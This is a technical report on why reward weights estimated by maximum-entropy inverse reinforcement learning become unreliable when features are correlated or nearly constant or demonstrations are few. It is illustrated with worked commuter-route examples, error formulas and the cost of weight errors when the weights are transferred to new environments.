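# Ill-conditioned reward weights in inverse reinforcement learning: correlated features and finite demonstrations

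## How reward weights are estimated from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent values from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the inverse problem as finding the reward that best explains a policy or a set of observed trajectories. This is useful partly because rewards are hard to write by hand when several aims conflict. A reward can also stay useful when the surroundings change in ways that would make copied behaviour fail.

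Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the analyst chose in advance, and estimate only the weights. With limited demonstrations, the precision of these estimates depends on how the features vary together. If two features almost always increase and decrease together, their weights are hard to estimate separately.

### A driver's trips as a decision process

Suppose a driver crosses a city to the same office each morning and cares about travel time and distance. A Markov decision process describes this trip with states (the road segment the car is on), actions (the turns open at the next junction), transition probabilities (where each turn leads) and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car reached the current one. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory $\tau$ is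 the record of one whole trip.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a model of this kind for Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 actions. The destination was an absorbing state, where the trip ends and costs stop. They had GPS traces of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in twelve weeks, and they summarised each route by 22 counts, which recorded the miles on each category of road and the number of each kind of turn.

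Those counts are features. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of feature values for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a linear reward has the form

$$r_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a),$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown list of weights. Adding up the features along a trip gives the feature return $\phi(\tau)$, and the trip's total reward is $\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)$. For the commuter, $\phi(\tau)$ has two entries, total minutes and total kilometres, and both weights are negative because both are costs. Transport economists use the same weighted sum: Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review models in which a route's utility combines travel time, cost, turns and road class, and in which the weights yield quantities such as the value of an hour saved. There the weights themselves are the product, and a good prediction of routes is not enough.

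Suppose the commuter can take a motorway route of 16 km in 15 minutes or a town route of 10 km in 20 minutes. If the true weights are −1 per minute and −0.5 per kilometre, the reward is −15 − 8 = −23 for the motorway and −20 − 5 = −25 for the town route.

### The maximum-entropy fit

A model in which drivers always maximise reward is inconsistent with their sometimes taking the town route, which has a lower reward. Such a model also does not determine the reward weights, because weights of zero make every route equally good and so fit any demonstrations.

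Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning replaces the flawless driver with one who favours better routes without always taking the best. The soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus $\beta$ times entropy, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions and $\beta$, the temperature, sets how random the choices are. One computes the policy backwards from the end of the trip:

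$$Q_t(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big],\qquad V_t(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)/\beta},$$

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=e^{(Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s))/\beta}.$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and behaving soft-optimally afterwards, and $V_t(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that every action keeps a positive probability, that a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and that a temperature close to zero approximates strict maximisation. The motorway's advantage for the commuter is 2 units of reward, so the commuter takes it with probability 88% at $\beta=1$, 73% at $\beta=2$ and 98% at $\beta=0.5$. Only the ratio $\theta/\beta$ affects these probabilities, so an analyst has to fix the temperature to give the weights a scale. Ziebart and colleagues implicitly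 set it to 1.

When transitions are deterministic, so that each turn always leads to the same road, the probabilities of the separate turns multiply to give a trajectory probability proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)/\beta}$. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, however they branch. Ziebart and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model that applies the same exponential rule at each junction but scores each turn by the best route beyond it. In their example, three equally good paths join two points, and two of the paths share their first stretch. The earlier model gives the separate path a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, while the maximum entropy model gives each path a third.

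To fit the weights, take $n$ demonstrated trips and average their feature returns:

$$\hat\phi=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(\tau_i).$$

Then choose the weights that minimise

$$\hat L(\theta)=J^*(\theta)-\theta\cdot\hat\phi,$$

where $J^*(\theta)$ is the highest value of reward plus $\beta$ times entropy that any policy can reach under the weights $\theta$. This is the form that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse. The loss compares the best achievable value under some candidate weights with the reward that the demonstrations earned under the same weights. (The demonstrator's own entropy is missing from the second term, but it does not depend on $\theta$ and so does not move the minimum.) For any one policy the expression is a straight-line function of $\theta$, and $J^*$ takes the maximum over policies. A maximum of straight-line functions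 is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

The gradient, which gives the slope of the loss in each weight, is

$$\nabla\hat L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\phi(\tau)]-\hat\phi.$$

The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is the difference between the model's expected features and the demonstrator's features. A small change in $\theta$ changes the reward of every trip in proportion to its features. It also shifts the policy, but the policy is already optimal, so this shift has no first-order effect on the optimal value $J^*$.

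Suppose the commuter took the motorway on 88 of 100 mornings. The demonstrated averages are then 15.6 minutes and 15.28 km. The search starts with both weights at zero, where the model gives each route a probability of one half and the averages are 17.5 minutes and 13 km. Subtracting the demonstrated averages from these gives the gradient, (1.9, −2.28). A downhill step therefore lowers the weight on minutes and raises the weight on kilometres. The search stops when the model's averages match the demonstrated ones.

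The estimation stops near (−0.16, +0.20). These weights reproduce the 88% exactly, but they describe a commuter who enjoys extra kilometres. The choice between two fixed routes provides only one number, the motorway's advantage, which is not enough to determine two weights. Trips that trade minutes against kilometres at other rates would provide more such numbers.

### When the fit is also maximum likelihood

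Maximum likelihood, the standard method of statistical estimation, chooses the weights that make the observed actions most probable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the maximum-entropy loss equals $\beta$ times the negative log-likelihood in expectation, that is, with unlimited data. The equality also holds on a finite sample if the transitions are deterministic. If the starting point varies, $J^*$ must be averaged over the starting points in the sample instead of their true distribution.

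When transitions are random, the maximum-entropy loss and the likelihood are no longer equal on a finite sample. If a drawbridge on the motorway route happens to be up less often than usual one month, the commuter's average time falls even though no preference has changed. The maximum-entropy loss uses total minutes, so it includes this luck. The likelihood uses only the probability of each turn given where the car was, so the state of the bridge does not affect it. The difference has mean zero and shrinks as trips accumulate, but in a small sample it is another source of error in the weights.

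The case for using the likelihood is weaker when transitions are random, because the negative log-likelihood need not be convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a process with two states, two actions and two steps, and a single observed trajectory. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at one weight vector, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between them, which is impossible for a convex function. A downhill search may therefore stop at weights that do not minimize it, and they leave open whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute in that setting. The choice of whether to use the likelihood does not arise for road networks with fixed connections.

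### Why the demonstrated averages are noisy

Ideally, the fit would use the demonstrator's true mean feature return, $\phi^{E}$, which is the average over infinitely many trips, but an analyst has only $\hat\phi$, the average over the observed trips. The commuter takes the town route with probability 12% each morning, but might take it 9 or 16 times in 100 mornings.

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a single draw lies from the mean. Its square is the variance. The standard deviation of the commuter's travel time is about 1.6 minutes. An average over $n$ independent trips varies less. Its standard error, the typical distance between the sample average and the true mean, is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. With 100 trips the standard error is 0.16 minutes, and halving it takes 400 trips.

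Covariance measures whether two quantities deviate from their means together. It is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The commuter's minutes and kilometres have a negative covariance because the slower route is shorter. On most road networks, longer trips take more time, so the covariance would probably be positive. A covariance matrix has the features' variances on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere.

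Ziebart and colleagues were aware of the noise. They observe that a standard probability bound limits the error in the feature averages, and that this bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. That is reassuring about $\hat\phi$, but it does not settle how far off the weights are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write the connection in one line:

$$\hat L(\theta)=L(\theta)-\theta\cdot(\hat\phi-\phi^{E}),$$

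where $L$ is the loss with unlimited data. Sampling noise adds a term that is linear in the weights, so it tilts the bowl and leaves its curvature alone. If the curvature along some direction is $h$ and the tilt is $\delta$, the lowest point moves by about $\delta/h$. A tilt that hardly matters across a steep valley can send the minimum a long way along a flat one.

### Unidentifiable and ill-conditioned weights

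The information matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, which give the loss's curvature in every direction of weight space. $H$ has as many perpendicular eigenvectors as there are weights, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. A large eigenvalue means that the data determine the corresponding combination of weights precisely.

Two versions of the commuter's city show what happens when an eigenvalue is zero and when it is merely small.

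If every road runs at 60 km/h, each kilometre takes exactly one minute, so minutes and kilometres are duplicate features. Weights of (−1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −1) on minutes and kilometres both give every route a reward of −1.5 per kilometre, and no number of demonstrated trips can distinguish between them.

*Nearly duplicate features.* In one district, a kilometre takes 1.1 minutes. A one-kilometre detour there reduces the reward by 1.6 under the first pair of weights and by 1.55 under the second, so at $\beta=1$ the driver declines it 83.2% of the time under the first pair and 82.5% under the second.

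In the uniform city the weights are unidentifiable because $H$ has a zero eigenvalue along the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two weight vectors produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ along such zero-curvature directions, and that these directions do not depend on the true weights. They depend on the environment and the choice of features, so an analyst who knows both can in principle find them before collecting any trips.

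Duplicated features are only one reason that demonstrations can fail to determine the reward. Cao and colleagues show that even perfect knowledge of the policy leaves an unrestricted reward with one free number for every state. For example, adding a bonus for entering the old town and an equal penalty for leaving it changes no choice on a trip that starts and ends outside it. Restricting the reward to a few known features removes much of this freedom. *Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) uses such features as prior knowledge for this purpose.

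In the city with the slow district, the weights are identifiable, since unlimited data would single out one pair, but they are ill-conditioned. After 100 choices about that detour, the standard error of the observed share is 3.7 percentage points, about five times the gap between the two hypotheses. After 10,000 choices it is still half the gap. The sum of the two weights can be estimated quite accurately from any detour in the city. $H$ has one large eigenvalue and one small one, so its condition number, the ratio of the larger to the smaller, is high.

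Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that directions with lower curvature require more demonstrations, while no number of demonstrations is enough when the curvature is zero. Their method also treats the two cases differently. It removes the unidentifiable directions from the loss before fitting because, with random transitions, noise in $\hat\phi$ could otherwise move the estimate along a direction where the loss has no curvature to constrain it. Removing a weak direction, one with a small but nonzero eigenvalue, would discard information about the reward.

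The rest of this report is about ill-conditioning. It is the easier of the two problems to miss, because the loss has a single minimum, and an optimiser will find it and return definite weights whether the sample held 100 trips or 100,000.

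## Why correlated or nearly constant features make weights uncertain

An optimiser returns weights without a margin of error, but for a large sample one can calculate it from the information matrix $H$ and the covariance matrix of the feature returns. On a road network with fixed connections, the two matrices are proportional, so the precision of every weight depends on how much the features vary from trip to trip and how they vary together.

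### How the spread of features sets the curvature

With deterministic transitions and a fixed starting point, a trip has probability

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)/\beta}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau')/\beta}.$$

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses this model with $\beta=1$. The log-likelihood of one trip is then $\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)-\log Z(\theta)$. The first term is linear in the weights, so all the curvature comes from $\log Z$. The maximum-entropy loss has the same structure, with $J^*(\theta)=\beta\log Z(\theta)$.

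In the gradient of that loss, only the model's expected features depend on the weights, so the second derivatives measure how the expected features respond when a weight changes. A small increase in weight $j$ changes the probability of a trip at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p_\theta(\tau)}{\partial\theta_j}=\frac1\beta\,p_\theta(\tau)\,\big(\phi_j(\tau)-\mathbb{E}[\phi_j]\big).$$

Trips with more than the average amount of feature $j$ become more likely, and the others become less likely. Multiplying by $\phi_i(\tau)$ and summing over all trips gives

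$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_i]}{\partial\theta_j}=\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i,\phi_j),\qquad\text{so}\qquad H=\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(\tau)].$$

If two features rise and fall together across trips, increasing either weight changes the model's behaviour in nearly the same way. The two columns of $H$ are then nearly proportional, and one eigenvalue is close to zero.

For the commuter with two routes, the feature returns differ by 5 minutes and −6 kilometres, and the motorway's share of 88% gives a variance factor of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105. With $\beta=1$,

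$$H=0.105\begin{pmatrix}25&-30\\-30&36\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 6.4 along the direction (5, −6) and zero along (6, 5). The zero eigenvalue explains the odd weights the fit produced for this commuter, since the estimate (−0.16, +0.20) is the true pair (−1, −0.5) plus a multiple of (6, 5).

### When chance events add to the spread

With random transitions the covariance of the feature returns overstates the curvature, because part of the spread has nothing to do with the driver's choices. The right quantity is the feature advantage $A_t(s,a)$. It is the expected total of each feature after taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, minus the expected total for a driver who follows the usual policy from $s$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that

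$$H=\frac1\beta\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[A_t(s_t,a_t)\,A_t(s_t,a_t)^\top\big],$$

where the expectation is over trips under the soft-optimal policy. They also show that the covariance of the feature returns is the sum of an action part and a dynamics part. For a soft-optimal demonstrator the action part is exactly $\beta H$. The dynamics part collects the luck of the transitions, and it vanishes when transitions are deterministic.

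Suppose the motorway takes 14 minutes on nine mornings in ten and 24 minutes when the drawbridge is up. The average is still 15 minutes, so the commuter's choices do not change. The choice between routes still contributes 2.6 to the variance of the minutes, but the bridge adds 7.9. An analyst who calculated the curvature from the observed variance would think the trips four times as informative about the weight on minutes as they are.

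Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's decomposition also treats the starting point as random. In a data set of taxi trips from all over a city, some trips cover 2 km and others 20, so minutes and kilometres both vary widely. Most of that variation is between trips that start in different places. But the weights depend on differences between routes available from the same start, and these differences may be tiny. The raw feature returns can therefore vary widely even when $H$ has an eigenvalue close to zero.

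### From curvature to error

The tilt that sampling noise gives the loss, $\hat\phi-\phi^E$, moves the estimate by about $H^{-1}(\hat\phi-\phi^E)$, since the loss is approximately quadratic close to its minimum. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a single trip's feature return, an average over $n$ independent trips has covariance $\Sigma/n$, and the estimate therefore has covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\hat\theta]\approx\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\Sigma H^{-1}.$$

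Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take this formula from classical large-sample theory before proving bounds of the same order for finite samples.

With deterministic transitions and a soft-optimal demonstrator, $\Sigma=\beta H$ and the covariance reduces to $\beta H^{-1}/n$. Take an eigenvector $v$ of $H$ with length one and eigenvalue $h$. The standard error along $v$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{n\,h}}.$$

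If one direction has a hundredth of the curvature of another, the error along it is ten times as large. Errors along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated. Villin and colleagues picture the plausible weights as an ellipsoid that is wide in the directions where the demonstrations provide little information. The axes of this ellipsoid are the eigenvectors.

As the features vary less along a direction $v$, the noise shrinks, but the curvature shrinks faster, so the error in the weights grows. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the feature return along $v$. The tilt from noise is about $s/\sqrt n$ and the curvature is $s^2/\beta$, so their ratio, the error, is about $\beta/(s\sqrt n)$. Halving $s$ halves the noise and quarters the curvature, which doubles the error.

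Random transitions make matters worse, because they add noise without adding curvature. If $\Sigma_{\mathrm{dyn}}$ is the dynamics part of $\Sigma$, the variance along $v$ becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{n\,h}+\frac{v^\top\Sigma_{\mathrm{dyn}}v}{n\,h^2}.$$

The eigenvalue is squared in the second term, so luck adds the most error in directions where the curvature was already low. If an analyst already knew the commuter's weight on kilometres and estimated only the weight on minutes, the standard error after 100 trips would be 0.06 without the drawbridge and 0.12 with it. A likelihood fit ignores the drawbridge, so it would give 0.06 in both cases.

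A better algorithm cannot remove the remaining error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that $H$ equals $\beta$ times the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation narrows down a parameter. No unbiased estimator can have a smaller covariance than the inverse Fisher information divided by $n$. In the deterministic case, the maximum-entropy fit attains this limit in large samples.

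### A city with many routes

To see the formula at work with correlated features, give the driver a whole city of routes instead of two. Describe each route by the time and the distance it saves compared with the average route, with each saving measured in standard deviations. Both weights are now positive, since the driver likes savings. Before preferences act, that is, if the driver picked a route at random, the two savings $x=(x_1,x_2)$ would follow a normal distribution with mean zero, variances of 1 and correlation $\rho$:

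$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\\rho&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Connections are fixed, the temperature is 1, the true weights are (1, 0.5), and the analyst sees $n=100$ independent trips.

The driver's preferences multiply the probability of each route by $e^{\theta\cdot x}$. Completing the square in the exponent gives

$$-\tfrac12x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x+\theta\cdot x=-\tfrac12(x-\Sigma\theta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\Sigma\theta)+\tfrac12\theta^\top\Sigma\theta.$$

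The last term does not involve $x$, so the routes the driver takes also follow a normal distribution. Its covariance is still $\Sigma$, but its mean has moved from zero to $\Sigma\theta$. Two things follow. The information matrix is $\Sigma$ whatever the weights are, and the fit, which matches the model's mean to the demonstrated mean, has a closed form:

$$\hat\theta=\Sigma^{-1}\hat\phi.$$

In this example, the estimate has covariance $\Sigma^{-1}/n$ exactly, at any sample size, which is not true of most real problems. The example therefore isolates the effect of correlation from approximation errors and poor optimisation.

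When $\rho=0$, each weight has a standard error of 0.10, and the true weights lie ten and five standard errors from zero. When $\rho=0.98$, each standard error is 0.50. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ show which combination of the weights is estimated poorly. The eigenvalue is $1+\rho=1.98$ along (1, 1), where the weights rise together, and $1-\rho=0.02$ along (1, −1), where one rises and the other falls. So the sum of the weights has a standard error of 0.10, while their difference has a standard error of 1.0.

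| Correlation $\rho$ | Condition number | Error of each weight | Error of the sum | Error of the difference | Chance that the second weight has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.5% |
| 0.98 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 0.998 | 999 | 1.58 | 0.10 | 3.16 | 38% |

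The sum becomes slightly easier to estimate as the correlation grows, because a trip that saves a lot of time also saves a lot of distance, and the driver's liking for both shows up strongly. The difference becomes steadily harder to estimate. At $\rho=0.98$, the analyst would wrongly conclude that this driver enjoys extra distance in 16% of samples, and would rank distance above time in 31% of samples.

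A small sampling error can change the estimated weights substantially. At $\rho=0.98$ the driver's true mean savings are (1.49, 1.48), and inverting them gives the true weights, (1, 0.5). Now suppose the 100 trips average (1.50, 1.47) instead. Each average is off by 0.01, a tenth of its standard error, but the gap between them is 0.03 instead of 0.01. Dividing that gap by $1-\rho=0.02$ gives a difference of 1.5 between the weights, and the estimate is (1.5, 0). If the averages are (1.48, 1.49), the estimate is (0.5, 1.0), which reverses the driver's priorities. Both samples are plausible, because each changes the gap by 0.02, which is one standard deviation.

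The loss barely distinguishes these candidates. If the sample averages equal the true means, the 100 trips are only about 1.6 times as probable under the true weights as under (1.5, 0), but more than $10^{21}$ times as probable as under (1.5, 1.0). Both wrong answers differ from the truth by 0.5 in each weight, so the ordinary distance between weight vectors is a poor guide to how well the data distinguish them.

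The same problem affects other estimators of a linear reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) estimates reward coefficients for dynamic discrete choice models, which econometricians use to study sequential choices. It first recovers a normalised reward for each action and then fits the features to that reward, which gives $\theta_n=G_n^{-1}b_n$. The matrix $G_n$ averages the products of the features with each other over the observed states, and $b_n$ contains their products with the recovered reward, plus a correction for errors in the earlier steps. If two features are nearly collinear across states and actions, $G_n$ has a small eigenvalue, and its inverse magnifies any error left in $b_n$.

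### A feature that hardly varies

A feature that barely varies also has an uncertain weight, even if it is uncorrelated with the other features, so a table of correlations would not reveal the problem. Suppose the second feature is instead the toll saved, in euros, which is uncorrelated with time but has a standard deviation of only 0.1 because most routes in the city have about the same toll. The matrix $H$ is then diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.01. The standard error is still 0.10 for the weight on time, but it is $1/(0.1\times\sqrt{100})=1.0$ for the weight on tolls. If the true weight on tolls is 0.5 per euro, the estimate has the wrong sign in 31% of samples.

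Nearly collinear features cause the same problem as a nearly constant one, because some combination of them barely varies. At $\rho=0.98$, the driver's time and distance savings each have a standard deviation of 1, but their difference has a standard deviation of 0.2. An analyst could instead describe each route by the average of the two savings and their difference, which are uncorrelated. The weight on the difference is half the difference between the old weights, and its standard error is 0.5, as the earlier calculation implies. Redefining the features removes the correlation, but it adds no trips that would help separate the weight on time from the weight on distance.

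A small standard deviation is harmless if it results only from the choice of units. Suppose distance saved has a standard deviation of 1 km, is uncorrelated with time and carries a weight of 0.5 per kilometre. With 100 trips the weight has a standard error of 0.10, so it is five standard errors from zero. If the analyst records distance in units of 10 km, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 and the standard error rises to 1.0. But the weight also rises, to 5 per unit, so it is still five standard errors from zero. The toll has the same standard deviation and standard error as the rescaled distance, but its weight is 0.5, which is only half a standard error from zero.

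In both cases $H$ has an eigenvalue of 0.01 and a condition number of 100, so neither number distinguishes a choice of units from a shortage of evidence. The weight times the feature's standard deviation, $\theta s$, does distinguish them. It measures how much the feature's usual variation matters to the driver. With uncorrelated features, the weight lies $\theta s\sqrt n/\beta$ standard errors from zero, and this figure does not depend on the units.

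Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes condition numbers easier to compare but adds no information about the weights. After this rescaling, the toll's eigenvalue is 1 and its standard error is 0.10, but its weight is 0.05, so the standard error is twice the weight. The uncertainty per euro is unchanged, and it would matter in a city where tolls differ by whole euros. Rescaling also doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by correlated features, because the correlation between two features does not depend on their units.

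### A demonstrator who is too consistent

Sometimes a feature could vary widely in the environment but is nearly constant in the demonstrations because the demonstrator almost always makes the same choice. Suppose one of two otherwise equal routes runs through an underpass that floods. The feature is 1 if a trip uses the underpass and 0 if it doesn't, and the driver's penalty for it is $w$. At a temperature of 1, the driver avoids the underpass with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, so a driver who avoids it 99% of the time has a penalty of $\log 99$, or about 4.6.

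It is clear from such a driver's choices that the underpass is bad, but much less clear how bad. Penalties of 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2 mean avoiding it 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% of the time, so the expected number of trips through it in 100 is 1, 0.1 and 0.01. At 99% avoidance, the variance of the feature is $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$, almost the same as the toll's, and the large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 1.0 for the penalty.

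A driver who made more mistakes would reveal more. For a single two-way choice with a known temperature, the relative error of the penalty is

$$\frac{\beta}{w\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the better option. After 100 trips this comes to 50% for a driver who is right 60% of the time and 15% for one who is right 92% of the time, which is the minimum. It then rises again, to 22% at 99% and 46% at 99.9%. A driver who chooses almost at random shows little preference of any kind, and a nearly perfect one shows the direction of the preference without its strength. (The normal distribution of routes in the larger city hides this effect. It always contains some route with still greater savings, so the spread of the driver's choices never collapses.)

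Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a similar pattern in longer tasks. They simulated demonstrators in 20 random decision processes with ten states and two actions, and computed exactly how much a learner with the right model of the demonstrator could infer about the reward. With demonstrations of 30 steps, the learner inferred the reward better from a randomly noisy demonstrator than from a perfectly rational one, and the best noise level they tried corresponds to a temperature of 0.1. They also proved that the advantage of noisy over perfect choice can be arbitrarily large. The result depends on the learner knowing what kind of errors the demonstrator makes. When they had the learner treat a systematically biased demonstrator as merely noisy, its inference could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior.

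### When the sample contains no exception

The standard error of 1.0 for the underpass is itself too optimistic. With probability $0.99^{100}=0.37$, the 100 trips contain no passage through the underpass at all. The log-likelihood is then

$$-100\log(1+e^{-w}),$$

which increases with $w$ and approaches zero without reaching it. Every larger penalty fits better than the one before, so no finite estimate exists. Nor can the model's average ever match the demonstrated average, which is exactly zero, since a soft-optimal policy never rules an action out.

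An optimiser will still stop at a finite penalty, because it halts once the gradient per trip falls below a set tolerance. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ it returns a penalty of 13.8, and with $10^{-8}$ it returns 18.4. The difference comes from the analyst's choice of tolerance, not from the driver's behaviour.

When a sample contains a few exceptions, the estimate is finite but changes sharply with their number. One exception, which also has a probability of 37%, gives an estimate of 4.6, two give 3.9, and three give 3.5. The estimate is therefore either infinite or one of a few widely spaced values, which a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.0 describes badly. The large-sample formula is unreliable whenever the expected number of exceptions is this small.

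Geyer (2009) treats the general problem for exponential families in *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*. These are models whose log-likelihood is a linear term minus a function of the parameters alone, and they include the maximum-entropy model on a fixed road network. Geyer calls a direction in which the likelihood never decreases, however far one goes, a direction of recession. A direction along which the likelihood is constant, like the commuter's (6, 5), is a special case. In the underpass example, the likelihood keeps rising instead. Along a direction that is only weak, the likelihood has a maximum at a finite distance, even if it is nearly flat around that maximum.

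Even when the estimate is infinite, the data can bound the weight on one side. Geyer constructs a one-sided confidence interval by finding the parameter value at which the observed data would have a probability of 5%. For the underpass, 100 avoidances in a row have that probability when the penalty $w$ is about 3.5, so the interval runs from 3.5 to infinity and contains the true value of 4.6.

With several features, a combination of them can make the weights uncertain even though each feature varies. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) gives the geometric condition for logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The condition uses the smallest convex shape that contains every possible value of the feature totals. If the observed total lies on the boundary of this shape, the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist in the usual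 sense. A soft-optimal policy always produces feature averages inside the boundary, so it can approach the averages of such a sample but never match them.

Suppose the analyst adds 50 mornings to the original commuter's data. On these mornings the motorway is closed, and the commuter chooses between the town route and a detour that is 3 minutes slower and 3 km longer. The detour's reward is 4.5 units lower, so the commuter refuses it 98.9% of the time. In principle these mornings repair the earlier defect, since the loss now has some curvature along (6, 5). But with probability 58% the commuter refuses the detour on all 50 mornings. Lowering the two weights by amounts in the ratio 6 to 5 then makes the refusals ever more probable without changing the probabilities of choosing the motorway or the town route when both are open. Both weights therefore diverge to minus infinity, even though the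 commuter sometimes took the motorway and sometimes the town route.

*Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) traces every such failure, across a broad class of regression models, to a linear combination of the explanatory variables. The separation is called complete if the combination predicts all of the outcomes perfectly, and quasi-complete if it predicts only some of them perfectly, as it does for the commuter.

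Divergence is easy to mistake for collinearity. As the fitted penalty grows, the model's probability of entering the underpass falls towards zero, and so does the variance that makes up $H$. Geyer notes that a nearly singular Fisher information matrix means either that the estimate does not exist or that the predictors are nearly collinear. Standard software may not detect either problem. In one of his examples, a model with 64 parameters for a table of 128 counts, the statistical package R returned an ordinary-looking fit without warning, although the correct estimate was at infinity and assigned a mean of exactly zero to 16 of the counts.

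## When inaccurate weights matter and when they do not

Badly wrong weights can still predict a driver's trips almost perfectly, so whether the error matters depends on what the weights are for. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines a separate loss for each use of a learned reward. If the reward is used to copy the demonstrator's policy, the loss is the difference between the copy's return and the demonstrator's. If it is used to plan in a new environment, the loss is how far the plan's return falls short of the best achievable there. If the goal is to recover the reward itself, the loss is the distance between the estimated reward and the true one.

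### What a weight error costs

Suppose a planner computes the soft-optimal policy for the estimated weights $\hat\theta$, while the driver's true weights are $\theta$. Let $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta$ be the error, $J'(\theta)$ the highest value of reward plus $\beta$ times entropy in the environment of use, and $\phi'$ the planner's expected feature return there. The planner's policy has value $J'(\hat\theta)$ under the estimated weights. Under the true weights its entropy is the same but its reward is lower by $\Delta\cdot\phi'$, so the driver loses

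$$J'(\theta)-\big[J'(\hat\theta)-\Delta\cdot\phi'\big].$$

Since $\phi'$ is the gradient of $J'$ at $\hat\theta$, the bracket is the tangent to $J'$ at $\hat\theta$, extended to $\theta$. The loss is the gap between a curve and its tangent, which has no first-order term:

$$\text{loss}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H'\Delta.$$

Here $H'$ is the information matrix of the environment where the learned weights are used. Villin and colleagues give an exact version, which averages $H'$ along the line from $\hat\theta$ to $\theta$, counting points near $\hat\theta$ more heavily.

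The demonstrations determine the typical size of $\Delta$ through the source environment's matrix $H$. With deterministic transitions in the source and a soft-optimal demonstrator, the expected loss is

$$\frac{\beta}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H'H^{-1}\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. A weak direction of $H$ is therefore harmless if $H'$ has little curvature along it too, and costly if $H'$ has a lot.

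### One estimate, several cities

In the city with many routes, $J'$ is exactly quadratic, so the formula has no approximation error. With a correlation of 0.98 between time and distance savings and true weights of (1, 0.5), the plausible wrong estimate (1.5, 0) has an error of (0.5, −0.5), which lies along the weak direction. The resulting loss is 0.005 in the source city and 0.25 in a new city where the two savings have the same variances but no correlation.

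The average loss over all samples of 100 trips is 0.010 in the source city and 0.25 in the uncorrelated one, 25 times as much. A useful baseline for both figures is the loss from ignoring the demonstrations and choosing routes at random, which is $\tfrac12\theta^\top H'\theta$.

| Correlation in the city of use | Expected loss with the learned weights | Loss from choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
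| 0.98 | 0.010 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.030 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| −0.9 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

In the last city, faster routes tend to be longer, as they were for the commuter who chose between the motorway and the town. The learned weights do worse there on average than no weights at all. The two do equally well when the correlation between travel time and distance is about −0.5.

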